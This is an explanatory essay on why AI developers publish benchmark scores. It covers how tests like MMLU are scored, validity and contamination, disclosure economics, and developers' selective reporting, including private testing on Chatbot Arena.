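# Why AI developers publish benchmark scores, and how far those scores track real-world capability

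## What a benchmark score is and how model launches came to carry them

A company that releases a new AI model usually publishes a table of its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions in law, medicine or mathematics, and others consist of programming tasks or office work. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their competitors put the headline scores in a launch announcement, which is a public post or press release. They often publish a longer list in a technical report, which some developers call a system card or model card. A score that a developer measures and publishes for its own model is called a self-reported score.

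Buyers and investors read benchmark scores as evidence of what a model can do. A score sometimes overstates a model's ability because the model saw the questions during training, and sometimes understates it because the answer key is wrong or the test was set up badly. To tell which, readers need to know roughly how the score is produced.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of items (individual questions or tasks), an answer key or other standard of correctness, and a scoring rule that turns answers into a number. Running it on a model also requires a harness, the software that gives the model the items, supplies any tools, and marks the answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what such tests can prove, gives a slightly different list: a learning problem, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a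 metric, and a public leaderboard. That list describes an older kind of benchmark that came with its own training data, whereas today's language models have usually trained on a large part of the internet before being tested.

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, use a definition under which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared basis for comparison. This often happens by accident. One team uses a dataset because it is convenient, the team's paper does well, and anyone who wants to beat the result has to use the same data.

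The easiest benchmark for seeing how questions become a percentage score is MMLU, which nearly every large developer has reported at some point. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. One of the high-school mathematics questions is: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The correct answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps and 70 yaps equal 40 daps.

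In the original procedure, the harness begins the prompt with a line introducing multiple-choice questions, with answers, about high-school mathematics. It then adds up to five solved examples, the question with its four options, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the harness compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer, however small the margin. The correct answer, C, earns 1 and any other letter earns 0.

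The harness repeats this for all 14,079 questions in the test portion (the rest serve as examples and for tuning), and the score is simple arithmetic:

score = 100 × (sum of the marks) ÷ (number of questions)

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, or about 6,180. Guessing would give 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. They based that estimate on strong candidates' results where exam boards had published them, and on what they called "an educated guess" where they had not.

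The procedure doesn't check the model's reasoning, so a model that converted baps to yaps to daps gets the same mark as one that happened to lean towards C. Another harness might let the model write out its reasoning first and then extract the letter from the end of the text, which can change the score even when the questions stay the same.

### Four kinds of test

Launch tables mix different kinds of tests. Some are exams written for people, such as the Uniform Bar Exam for aspiring lawyers in the United States, or the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. These exams appeal to developers because they can compare a model with human test-takers and report a percentile as well as a score. But the examiners designed them for people, and could assume that a person who answers the questions well can also do much that the exam doesn't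 test.

Exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU use the format of an exam but are built to test models. GPQA Diamond, which followed in November 2023, has doctorate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam is harder still. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, describes it as built to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. The best models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year. New benchmarks of this kind tend to follow old ones because of saturation, which is when the best models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them.

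Each item in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives the model a real fault report from an open-source software project and the project's code. The model has to change the code, and the harness then runs tests to check whether the fault is gone. Many different repairs can pass, whereas a multiple-choice question has one correct letter. The model does not have to decide what the software should do. *SLR-Eval* (2026) classified 26 public coding benchmarks that developers had reported for their recent models and found that 24 fix the required behaviour in advance. None, according to its documentation, has tasks in which the model must judge whether the required behaviour is sound.

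Work-sample benchmarks, such as GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, imitate paid work. Office tasks have no single right answer, so somebody has to judge the finished work, which makes scores expensive. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered results on 64 benchmarks to build a price index for AI services, has GPQA Diamond scores for 255 models and GDPval scores for 11. GPQA Diamond is nearly two years older, which must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

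### From speech contests to launch announcements

The word "benchmark" came to AI from computer hardware. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use AI benchmarks, hardware benchmarks were originally meant to help buyers choose among a growing range of machines. AI researchers began sharing tests because they could not trust one another's reported results. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people handwrite the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method for reading handwriting, which its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate, was 19.6% accurate on this dataset. Highleyman offered to mail the dataset to anyone who would pay for copying and shipment. He warned that it was an incomplete standard, but according to Orr and Kang, who recount this history, people used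 it as a standard anyway.

Government funding turned the habit into a system. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had backed leading AI laboratories for decades with little checking of results. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech and would have to share their methods. DARPA would measure the programs' accuracy on recordings the teams had never heard, and the winner would get the grant.

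His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987. A system from Carnegie Mellon University that used rules written by linguists and engineers competed against a statistical system from the company BBN that many linguists regarded as dumb engineering. The statistical system won narrowly, and it won clearly a year later, when five more teams competed.

Some researchers hated the evaluations, and one compared them to being back in first grade. But the scores suited funders, who no longer had to rely on engineers to tell them whether a project was on track. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body that wasn't competing, did the measuring. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. In Koch and Peterson's account, funding was already shrinking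 and the contests were the remedy. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) instead says that the established methods' poor showing in 1987 helped bring on a long funding shortage. Koch and Peterson's account is more detailed and fits better with what Church and Hestness report.

These early organisers were wary of publicity. In 1992, DARPA and the standards institute founded the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems whose participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. Church and Kordoni (2022) write in *Emerging Trends* that the temptation to boast has been hard to resist.

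For the next two decades, benchmark scores appeared mainly in scientific papers. According to Koch and Peterson, a new best result became necessary, though not sufficient, for a paper to be accepted at the major machine-learning venues. The most famous of these results came from ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes that ran from 2010 until 2017, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet beat the competing programs by about 11 percentage points. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) calls it the widely acknowledged starting point of the shift to deep learning, the approach behind all of today's large models. A conference paper reported the score and explained the network, so other groups could build on it. The best reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% by 2015.

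MMLU also came from academic researchers. Models had matched people on two earlier language benchmarks, GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019), about a year after each was released. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted a broader test that would stay difficult for longer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published that March, broke with the pattern by putting a 34-row table of exams for people, from the bar exam to three levels of sommelier theory, ahead of the usual academic benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The headlines were about the bar exam. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile of test takers. A later re-analysis, recounted in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put the score at the 68th percentile among people who take the exam in July. The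 table also includes failures, with GPT-4 scoring 2 out of 5 on Advanced Placement English Literature and landing below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

OpenAI published GPT-4's scores but, citing competition and safety, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The AlexNet paper had offered a score as evidence for a method that readers could inspect. Outsiders could put questions to GPT-4 but could not rebuild it, so its scores were evidence about a commercial product rather than a published method.

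Google also published benchmark scores when it launched its Gemini models in December 2023, reporting results on more than 50 benchmarks and claiming the best result yet on 30 of them. By then chief executives were quoting scores themselves. *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, a July 2024 investigation by the American news outlet The Markup, cites Google's chief executive announcing that Gemini had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was "the first model to outperform human experts". The expert figure in the MMLU paper is 89.8%, an estimate based partly on guesswork, so Gemini's lead over it was 0.2 percentage points. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon told people that his company's latest model was "already around 82 MMLU".

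Model launches now routinely include benchmark scores. *SLR-Eval* counted 39 releases from six developers in the year to October 2026 that reported at least one public coding benchmark, 12 of them from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The list of recent releases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) shows MMLU still in use for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026. Academics have also begun to follow the companies' choice of benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected tests to audit by going through the headline tables of five release reports and keeping the benchmarks that appeared in at least two.

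### From a score to a job

Suppose a launch announcement gives a model 90% on a law exam, and a law firm wonders whether the model could draft its contracts. The argument from "scored 90% on test T" to "can do job J" rarely appears in full. Written out, it needs at least four premises:

1. The number is accurate. Someone who ran the same test again would get about the same score.
2. The items were fair. The model had not seen them in training, and the answer key is right.
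3. The test measures the ability it names, in this case legal reasoning.
4. That ability carries over to the job.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, where a measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. The measurement alone does not support the inference, and bolder inferences need more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, an image from the theory of educational testing, because one failed step can bring down the inference even if the others are sound.

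Accuracy depends partly on reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Rankings can be unreliable. In a 2017 contest that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. When the organisers drew fresh samples from the test data and ranked the entries again, the top model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time. A reliable score can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can read three kilos too heavy every morning.

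One threat to the fairness of a benchmark is contamination, the presence of its items or answers in a model's training data. Contamination is more likely because machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, whereas statisticians would lock them in a vault, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems used to test it during training, so it scored each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores.

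A benchmark score also depends on the answer key, and a poor key can give a weak system a higher score than a more sensible one. By one estimate, about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs have more than one plausible label, but the key allows only one. To make up for this, the contest's main scoring rule gave a program five guesses per picture. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a picture is labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A program that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

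Even when the test items are fair, a percentage score may not hold on a new set of them. When researchers built a second ImageNet test set using the original method, the programs did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much stronger evidence that one program is better than another than it is for any particular error rate.

Whether a law exam measures legal reasoning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, grants that GPT-4's bar exam result is impressive, since parts of the exam require drafting memos on complicated facts, but notes that the exam is known to overemphasise knowledge of the subject matter. This flaw is tolerable in a test for people but more serious for a language model,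 which has read far more law than any candidate and may use that knowledge to earn marks that examiners would take as a sign of judgement.

Inferring job performance from a measured ability depends on predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts performance outside the test. This requires separate evidence, because a test can measure an ability well and still predict little about performance in a particular workplace. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a 19-day outage of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which led by about 11 points on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, to compare the same developers' work with and without it. The developers' proposed code changes were no more likely to make it into the finished software when they had Fable 5.

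The study offers two explanations. The benchmark may not represent real programming, or the developers may have been giving the models only clear, simple tasks that the older one could already do. If the second is right, the 11-point improvement could be real and still matter a good deal to a team with harder tasks.

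## Why developers publish scores

An 11-point lead on a benchmark is worth announcing even if it makes no difference to a team's output, because most people who read a launch announcement have no better way to compare models. Buyers, investors, journalists, researchers and regulators want different things from the scores.

### Buyers who cannot look inside

A company choosing a model usually can't inspect its training data, and trying several models on its own work takes time. Even using a model may not reveal how good it is. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract instead of reading it won't notice if the summary leaves out a clause. Economists call a product whose quality buyers can't judge a credence good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) applies the term to AI and treats scores as a stand-in for the abilities that buyers can't see.

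In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a number helps. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Some participants knew nothing about the individual systems. Others saw each system's accuracy, but not a second score that represented how well it would handle new cases.

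Participants who saw neither score relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Those who saw the accuracy figure did not hand over more decisions, but they picked better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. Another group, who saw both scores, handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and as a result did about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision.

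So buyers can benefit from a single number, even an incomplete one. The experiment made this easier, though, because every system came with a true accuracy figure and no seller chose what to show.

Large buyers can run their own tests. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, built an internal benchmark from tasks such as nurturing sales leads and summarising service cases, according to Fortune (2025). A small firm is less likely to have the staff for that and will probably start with the published scores.

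### Investors and journalists who want a ranking

Journalists covering a launch have to say whether the new model is better than the old ones, and a table of scores lets them do so in a line. In April 2025, Fortune criticized media coverage for often comparing models by their average benchmark performance, which can mislead a business with particular needs.

It is harder to show that investors act on scores. Dave and colleagues assume, but don't measure, that venture capitalists, companies and governments steer money towards high scorers. Developers' own spending is indirect evidence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Few customers need a model that solves those puzzles, so publicity is the obvious reason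 to spend that much.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool. It gives two examples. Meta's former chief AI scientist admitted that the results for the company's Llama 4 model were "fudged a little bit", and OpenAI secretly helped pay for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, then used it to advertise its o3 model.

### Researchers and engineers

Researchers have expected comparable scores since contests like DARPA's. Mark Liberman called the conventions behind such contests the common task framework (Campolo, 2025, *State-of-the-Art*). Researchers trained under those conventions look for the score first and distrust a technical report without one.

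Engineers would need benchmarks even if nobody published the results. Benchmarks are quick and fairly cheap to run, as Eriksson and colleagues note, so a developer can use them throughout training to see whether a change has helped. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually open account of this. The team was building a family of French-English language models at Inria, a French public research institute, and had to choose the English training text. They trained four small models, each on 50 billion tokens (word fragments) from a different source, averaged each model's scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks, and kept the two sources whose models scored highest.

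By the time a model is ready, its developer already has plenty of scores, so adding the good ones to an announcement takes almost no extra work. But a team that selects training data by benchmark score is also training the model towards the test, even if the team never sees a test question. One of the two winning sources, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu, owes much of its success to favouring the subjects that benchmarks cover, according to earlier research that Godey and colleagues cite.

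### What the law requires

The main relevant law is the EU AI Act, which expects those who assess an AI system's risks to use suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, according to *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks also matter for deciding which models belong in that class, and for setting requirements on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The first two drafts of the Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, mention benchmarks as one way for developers of systemic-risk models to assess risk.

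The Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark. It requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models for the dangers they pose, but not to announce how well a model writes code or passes exams. The law can therefore explain some of the safety testing in a technical report, but very little of the benchmark table in a launch announcement.

In the United States, federal policy required some reporting by developers until 2025, when the government revoked the executive order behind it.

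### Why silence should count as bad news

The developer of the best model has an obvious reason to publish its scores. Developers of mediocre models publish theirs for a less obvious reason, which two economists proposed in 1981, before the question came up for AI.

If buyers can't tell good products from bad, all of them sell at the same price, and sellers of bad ones are happy to keep quiet about quality. Economists call this the lemons problem. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that sellers won't keep quiet for long if they can prove their claims.

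Suppose five developers have models that would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 70, so the developers with 80 and 90 can gain by publishing. Once they do, the three silent models average 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The last two average 55, so the developer with 60 follows, and buyers can work out that the remaining model would score 50. Economists call this unravelling.

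Grossman thought it reasonably obvious that competing sellers would disclose what they know about their goods, but found it remarkable that a monopolist would too. A monopolist might sell boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are in each box, buyers know that he knows, and he may stay silent but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven".

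In Grossman's general version, the seller names a set D of possible qualities and states truthfully that the product's quality is somewhere in it. Write p(i) for what buyers would pay if they knew the quality was i, and P(D) for what they pay after hearing D. A seller can always reveal the exact quality instead, so for every quality i whose seller chooses to say D:

P(D) ≥ p(i)

Now suppose sellers of several different qualities all say D. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay less than they would for the best of them. That price violates the inequality for the best seller, who does better by revealing the truth and so stops saying D. The next best seller then does the same, and so on until sellers of only one quality say D and buyers know what that quality is.

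*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1979) also concludes that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

### How well the argument fits AI

The argument depends on sellers telling the truth, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* stresses that this requires strong laws against fraud. The argument also works best for claims that outsiders can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. A benchmark score looks more like the weight, because a sceptic can rerun the test if the items are public and the model is on sale.

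In practice the sceptic also needs the developer's harness and effort setting, and the money to pay for the run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves (2026)* proposes a standard list of details for researchers to report. It concedes that a closed model's name doesn't identify which version someone tested, and that outsiders can't solve this problem. Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, found this year that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm their reports.

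Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, as they do with the apples. This premise fits AI badly because there are so many benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 from leading AI conferences alone, and no developer runs all of them. If a launch table leaves one out, the model may have done badly on it, or the developer may not have run it. A missing score is informative only for the few tests that every large developer is likely to have run. If a company announced a programming model without a score on the coding benchmark that all its rivals had reported, buyers would be right to wonder whether the model had done badly on it.

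Grossman also assumes that all buyers rank products in the same order. A law firm and a games studio may disagree about which of two AI models is better, so they have no single "worst" to assume. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several qualities and buyers have different tastes, a firm may choose to reveal nothing even though disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad.

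Finally, buyers have to infer that a missing score is probably low, and evidence from simpler markets suggests that many don't. Erlei and colleagues review research showing that makers of healthy foods tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy foods often don't. Demand shifts when governments make the labels compulsory, which suggests that many shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled food.

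Unravelling probably helps explain why a large developer rarely launches a model with no scores. It is a much weaker reason to believe that the published scores are complete. Readers expect a table of scores, but a developer can fill it with a dozen good results, and few readers will notice that a bad one is missing.

### What happens once scores pay

When a high score brings in money, developers have a reason to raise the score whether or not the model improves. Benchmark makers have a different problem, which is that a good test is expensive and wears out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both into a mathematical model. They write a published score s as

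s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the AI model's true quality, ξ is any systematic error, such as a boost from contamination, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning its power to tell the leading AI models apart. If σ² is the variance of ε, the variance of the random part is σ²/B², which quadruples when B halves.

A benchmark becomes less informative as the best AI models approach its maximum score. An item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what those models can do, so the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones. Fewer experts can write replacements at that level, and each round of replacements costs more. A developer can still publish its score on a saturated benchmark, and the score will look impressive to readers who don't know that the benchmark is saturated.

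Esposito and Zhang also conclude that private benchmark makers spend too little on validity. A good benchmark helps rival developers, buyers and regulators, most of whom never pay for it. If its maker captures a fifth of the total benefit, it will stop spending when another dollar brings it only one dollar back, even though that dollar would produce five dollars of benefit in total. Developers can spend on improving their AI models, on tuning them to the test, or on persuading benchmark makers to include items that suit them.

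Much of Esposito and Zhang's argument follows from its assumptions. If a benchmark's maker captures only part of the benefit, one line of algebra proves that the maker will underinvest in it. The empirical evidence is more limited. It covers more than 1,000 professionals recruited by micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The hardest quarter of tasks carried a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This fits the claim that the necessary experts are scarce, but it doesn't show how much a benchmark costs to maintain or what share of the benefit its maker captures. micro1 hosts the paper on its website and has an obvious interest in the conclusion that expert evaluators are scarce and valuable.

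Godey and colleagues ask a narrower question about whether a developer gains by letting test items into its training data. They came to it through their own work, in which they decided to leave benchmark items in their data because removing them would have put their models at a disadvantage against rivals that had not done so.

In their game, each developer picks a contamination level c between 0 (none) and 1 (training on nothing but test items). Its payoff is

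u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

The first term is the gain from scoring better than others, where c̄ is the other developers' average contamination and m is how much the advantage is worth. The term αc is the harm to the model's general quality. The developer is caught with probability p(c), which rises with c, and then incurs a penalty β. The last term, γ, is a fixed loss that applies only if c is above zero.

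If α is at least m, no developer contaminates. Otherwise, if the total gain covers the fixed cost, a developer raises c until the extra risk of punishment cancels the extra gain. Other developers' choices don't affect this decision, because they change a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever it chooses.

For illustration, suppose m is 10, α is 4, β is 10, γ is 0.5, and the chance of detection is c². Every developer then does best by choosing c = 0.3. Because all have contaminated equally, nobody gains an advantage, and each ends up with a payoff of −2.6 instead of the 0 they would have had if all had abstained. But a developer that abstains alone gets −3, so nobody wants to abstain first. If the penalty β doubles to 20, the gain from contaminating is smaller than the fixed cost, and every developer stops.

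The real values are unknown. Godey and colleagues think that m probably exceeds α currently, because the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than the quality of a model's writing. They also think detection is too unreliable to deter mild contamination. They acknowledge that the linear benefit in the formula doesn't match their own experimental results at high contamination levels. The game is most useful for showing that contamination can spread even if developers aren't unusually dishonest. A developer can contaminate passively by not checking its data for test items, and each has a reason not to check if its rivals aren't checking either.

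As a remedy, Esposito and Zhang recommend that a benchmark's makers keep its items secret and be open about how they run it. Dave and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested secrecy in a simulated market with six developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a regulator and the news media. Language models made the strategic decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, while fixed rules governed the customers.

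Each simulated AI model has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark rewards a mixture of them that is hidden from developers. Developers guess the mixture from their scores and direct their research accordingly. Published scores influence which model customers adopt, but customers' satisfaction depends on the model's actual abilities. Funders give more money to developers with high scores, who can then spend more on research. A gap between scores and satisfaction opens even though no developer sets out to cheat, because the benchmarks as a group give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do.

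When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private items, the gap shrank on 10 and widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on those three in all ten runs.

The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but the developers had put more effort into reasoning, which the other benchmarks tested. Suppose a model has 80 points for reasoning and 60 for knowledge. A public test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% gives it a score of 67. If the private version weights them equally, the score rises to 70, although the model is no more useful to a hospital.

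The simulation is therefore weaker evidence about secrecy than it first appears. Dave and colleagues represented a private test mainly as one that rewards a somewhat different mixture of abilities. When they kept the mixture the same and changed only the reporting, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. They also wrote the mixtures by hand, and when they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts any real market. Still, it suggests that an organisation replacing public items with secret ones should check that the new set tests the same things.

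### Do scores report value or help to create it?

In all three models, an AI system has some true quality, which a score reveals well or badly. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) take a more sociological view in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They argue that the benchmarks developers highlight at a launch work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements, and that companies use them to tell a story of progress and claim a place in the market.

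On this view, a score can help create the value it seems to measure. If a high score attracts investment, that money pays for more computing and staff, and the next model may be better as a result. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications critical of benchmarks and found that some scholars make a similar argument, that benchmarks change how developers train and use AI as well as describing it. Inria's choice of training data is a small example of this influence.

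But a company can't present its model however it likes if rivals report scores on the same test. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem (2025)* argues that a few dominant benchmarks give a crowded field common standards and make results easier to compare and reproduce. According to the study, the field can also get stuck with old tests, and some work becomes more visible than the rest. Stronger penalties for tuning models to the tests had limited effect in the study's simulation, whereas a large enough penalty stops the practice in the contamination game.

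Shared tests can also help outsiders. In DARPA's speech contests, a statistical system that many linguists looked down on won because it transcribed more accurately. More recently, the Inria team, made up of three doctoral students and four senior researchers working with public money, could compare its models with those of much larger developers on the same tests. Its models lagged behind most others of similar size, and the team published that result. Yet when the team had a language model judge the quality of the text each model wrote, an early version of the team's model tended to beat its rivals in both French and English, so the shared tests may have missed what it did best.

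Scores can be used to compare models only if developers report the same tests. Baack and colleagues argue that when companies choose which results to highlight, they put their market position ahead of scientific comparison.

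## Which tests a developer chooses to show

Baack and colleagues base that argument on a count of the benchmarks companies showed in 2025. They listed every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models from 11 large developers, seven in the United States and Europe and four in China. The announcements of 112 models mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. For 146 of them (63.2%), only one developer showed a score, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release.

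A buyer comparing two new models from their announcements will therefore often find few tests in common. The 63.2% figure slightly overstates the problem, because it counts a benchmark that appeared once the same as one that appeared everywhere. Nearly three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, and nobody would expect those to share many tests with a model that writes code.

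To find the most popular benchmarks, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers showing each test by the number of releases showing it, and took the square root. This stops a company with many releases from pushing its favourite to the top. The 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest came first, followed by GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. But even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most frequent test appeared in 24.5%. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones, and LiveCodeBench ranked first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, but 14th among closed ones.

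Developers sometimes presented the same test as measuring different abilities. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first labeled it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba variously listed it under instructions, "post-training" or "text". A reader comparing two announcements by category could easily conclude that one model is better at reasoning and the other at coding, even though both scores came from the same test.

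Companies also increasingly write the tests. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. Industry's share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, and 64.5% for those that Western developers showed. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone had created ten. A company that writes a test knows a lot about which tasks are hard for its own models, and it may be the only one with a reason to measure some new ability. Outside criticism seems to have little effect on which tests developers show. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after a July 2025 review had reported many wrong answers in it.

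The study has limits, most of which Baack and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one year, so it can't show whether developers' choices have become more or less alike. It leaves out technical reports, so a test missing from the count may have been in a longer document published the same day. One of the three researchers sorted the benchmarks into categories, although the other two reviewed the results. The biggest gap is that they could record only the tests developers showed, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others were run.

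### How true scores can give a false impression

The unpublished results matter even if every published number is correct. Suppose developers A and B have equally able models. Over many runs, each model would average 70% on each of 20 tests, but scores from single runs vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each developer runs all 20 tests once and publishes its best five scores.

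For 20 random draws from a bell curve, the five highest lie on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying these by 3 and adding 70 gives the scores that A can expect to publish:

75.6, 74.2, 73.4, 72.8 and 72.2, with an average of 73.6

A then adds B's scores on the same five tests. A chose these tests because its own model scored high on them by chance. B's model had only average luck on them, so it averages 70. Each developer's announcement shows its own model 3.6 points ahead, mostly on different tests, since two such sets of five share only 1.25 tests on average.

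A can show a larger lead by choosing the five tests on which it beat B by the most. The difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score alone (its standard deviation is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points), so the expected lead grows to 5.2 points.

Rerunning A's five tests would reveal this, because both models would average 70 the second time. But a rerun doesn't help when the models have real strengths and weaknesses. If A's model is better on five tests and B's on five others, A's lead on its chosen five will appear in every rerun, and a buyer who concludes from it that A's model is better in general will still be wrong. The buyer can avoid this mistake only by seeing the other 15 scores.

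Selection of this kind would produce the scattered choice of tests that Baack and colleagues found, but so would honest specialisation, with each company choosing tests that match its model's intended use. Three cases from 2024 and 2025 show in more detail how developers are able to choose.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also choose among its results on a single benchmark, if it can enter several times and keep the best one. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depended on models' results there.

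*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on the site in March 2025, just before launching Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, the start-up Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the results of these private tests, so a company could enter many variants and put forward the one that voters liked best.

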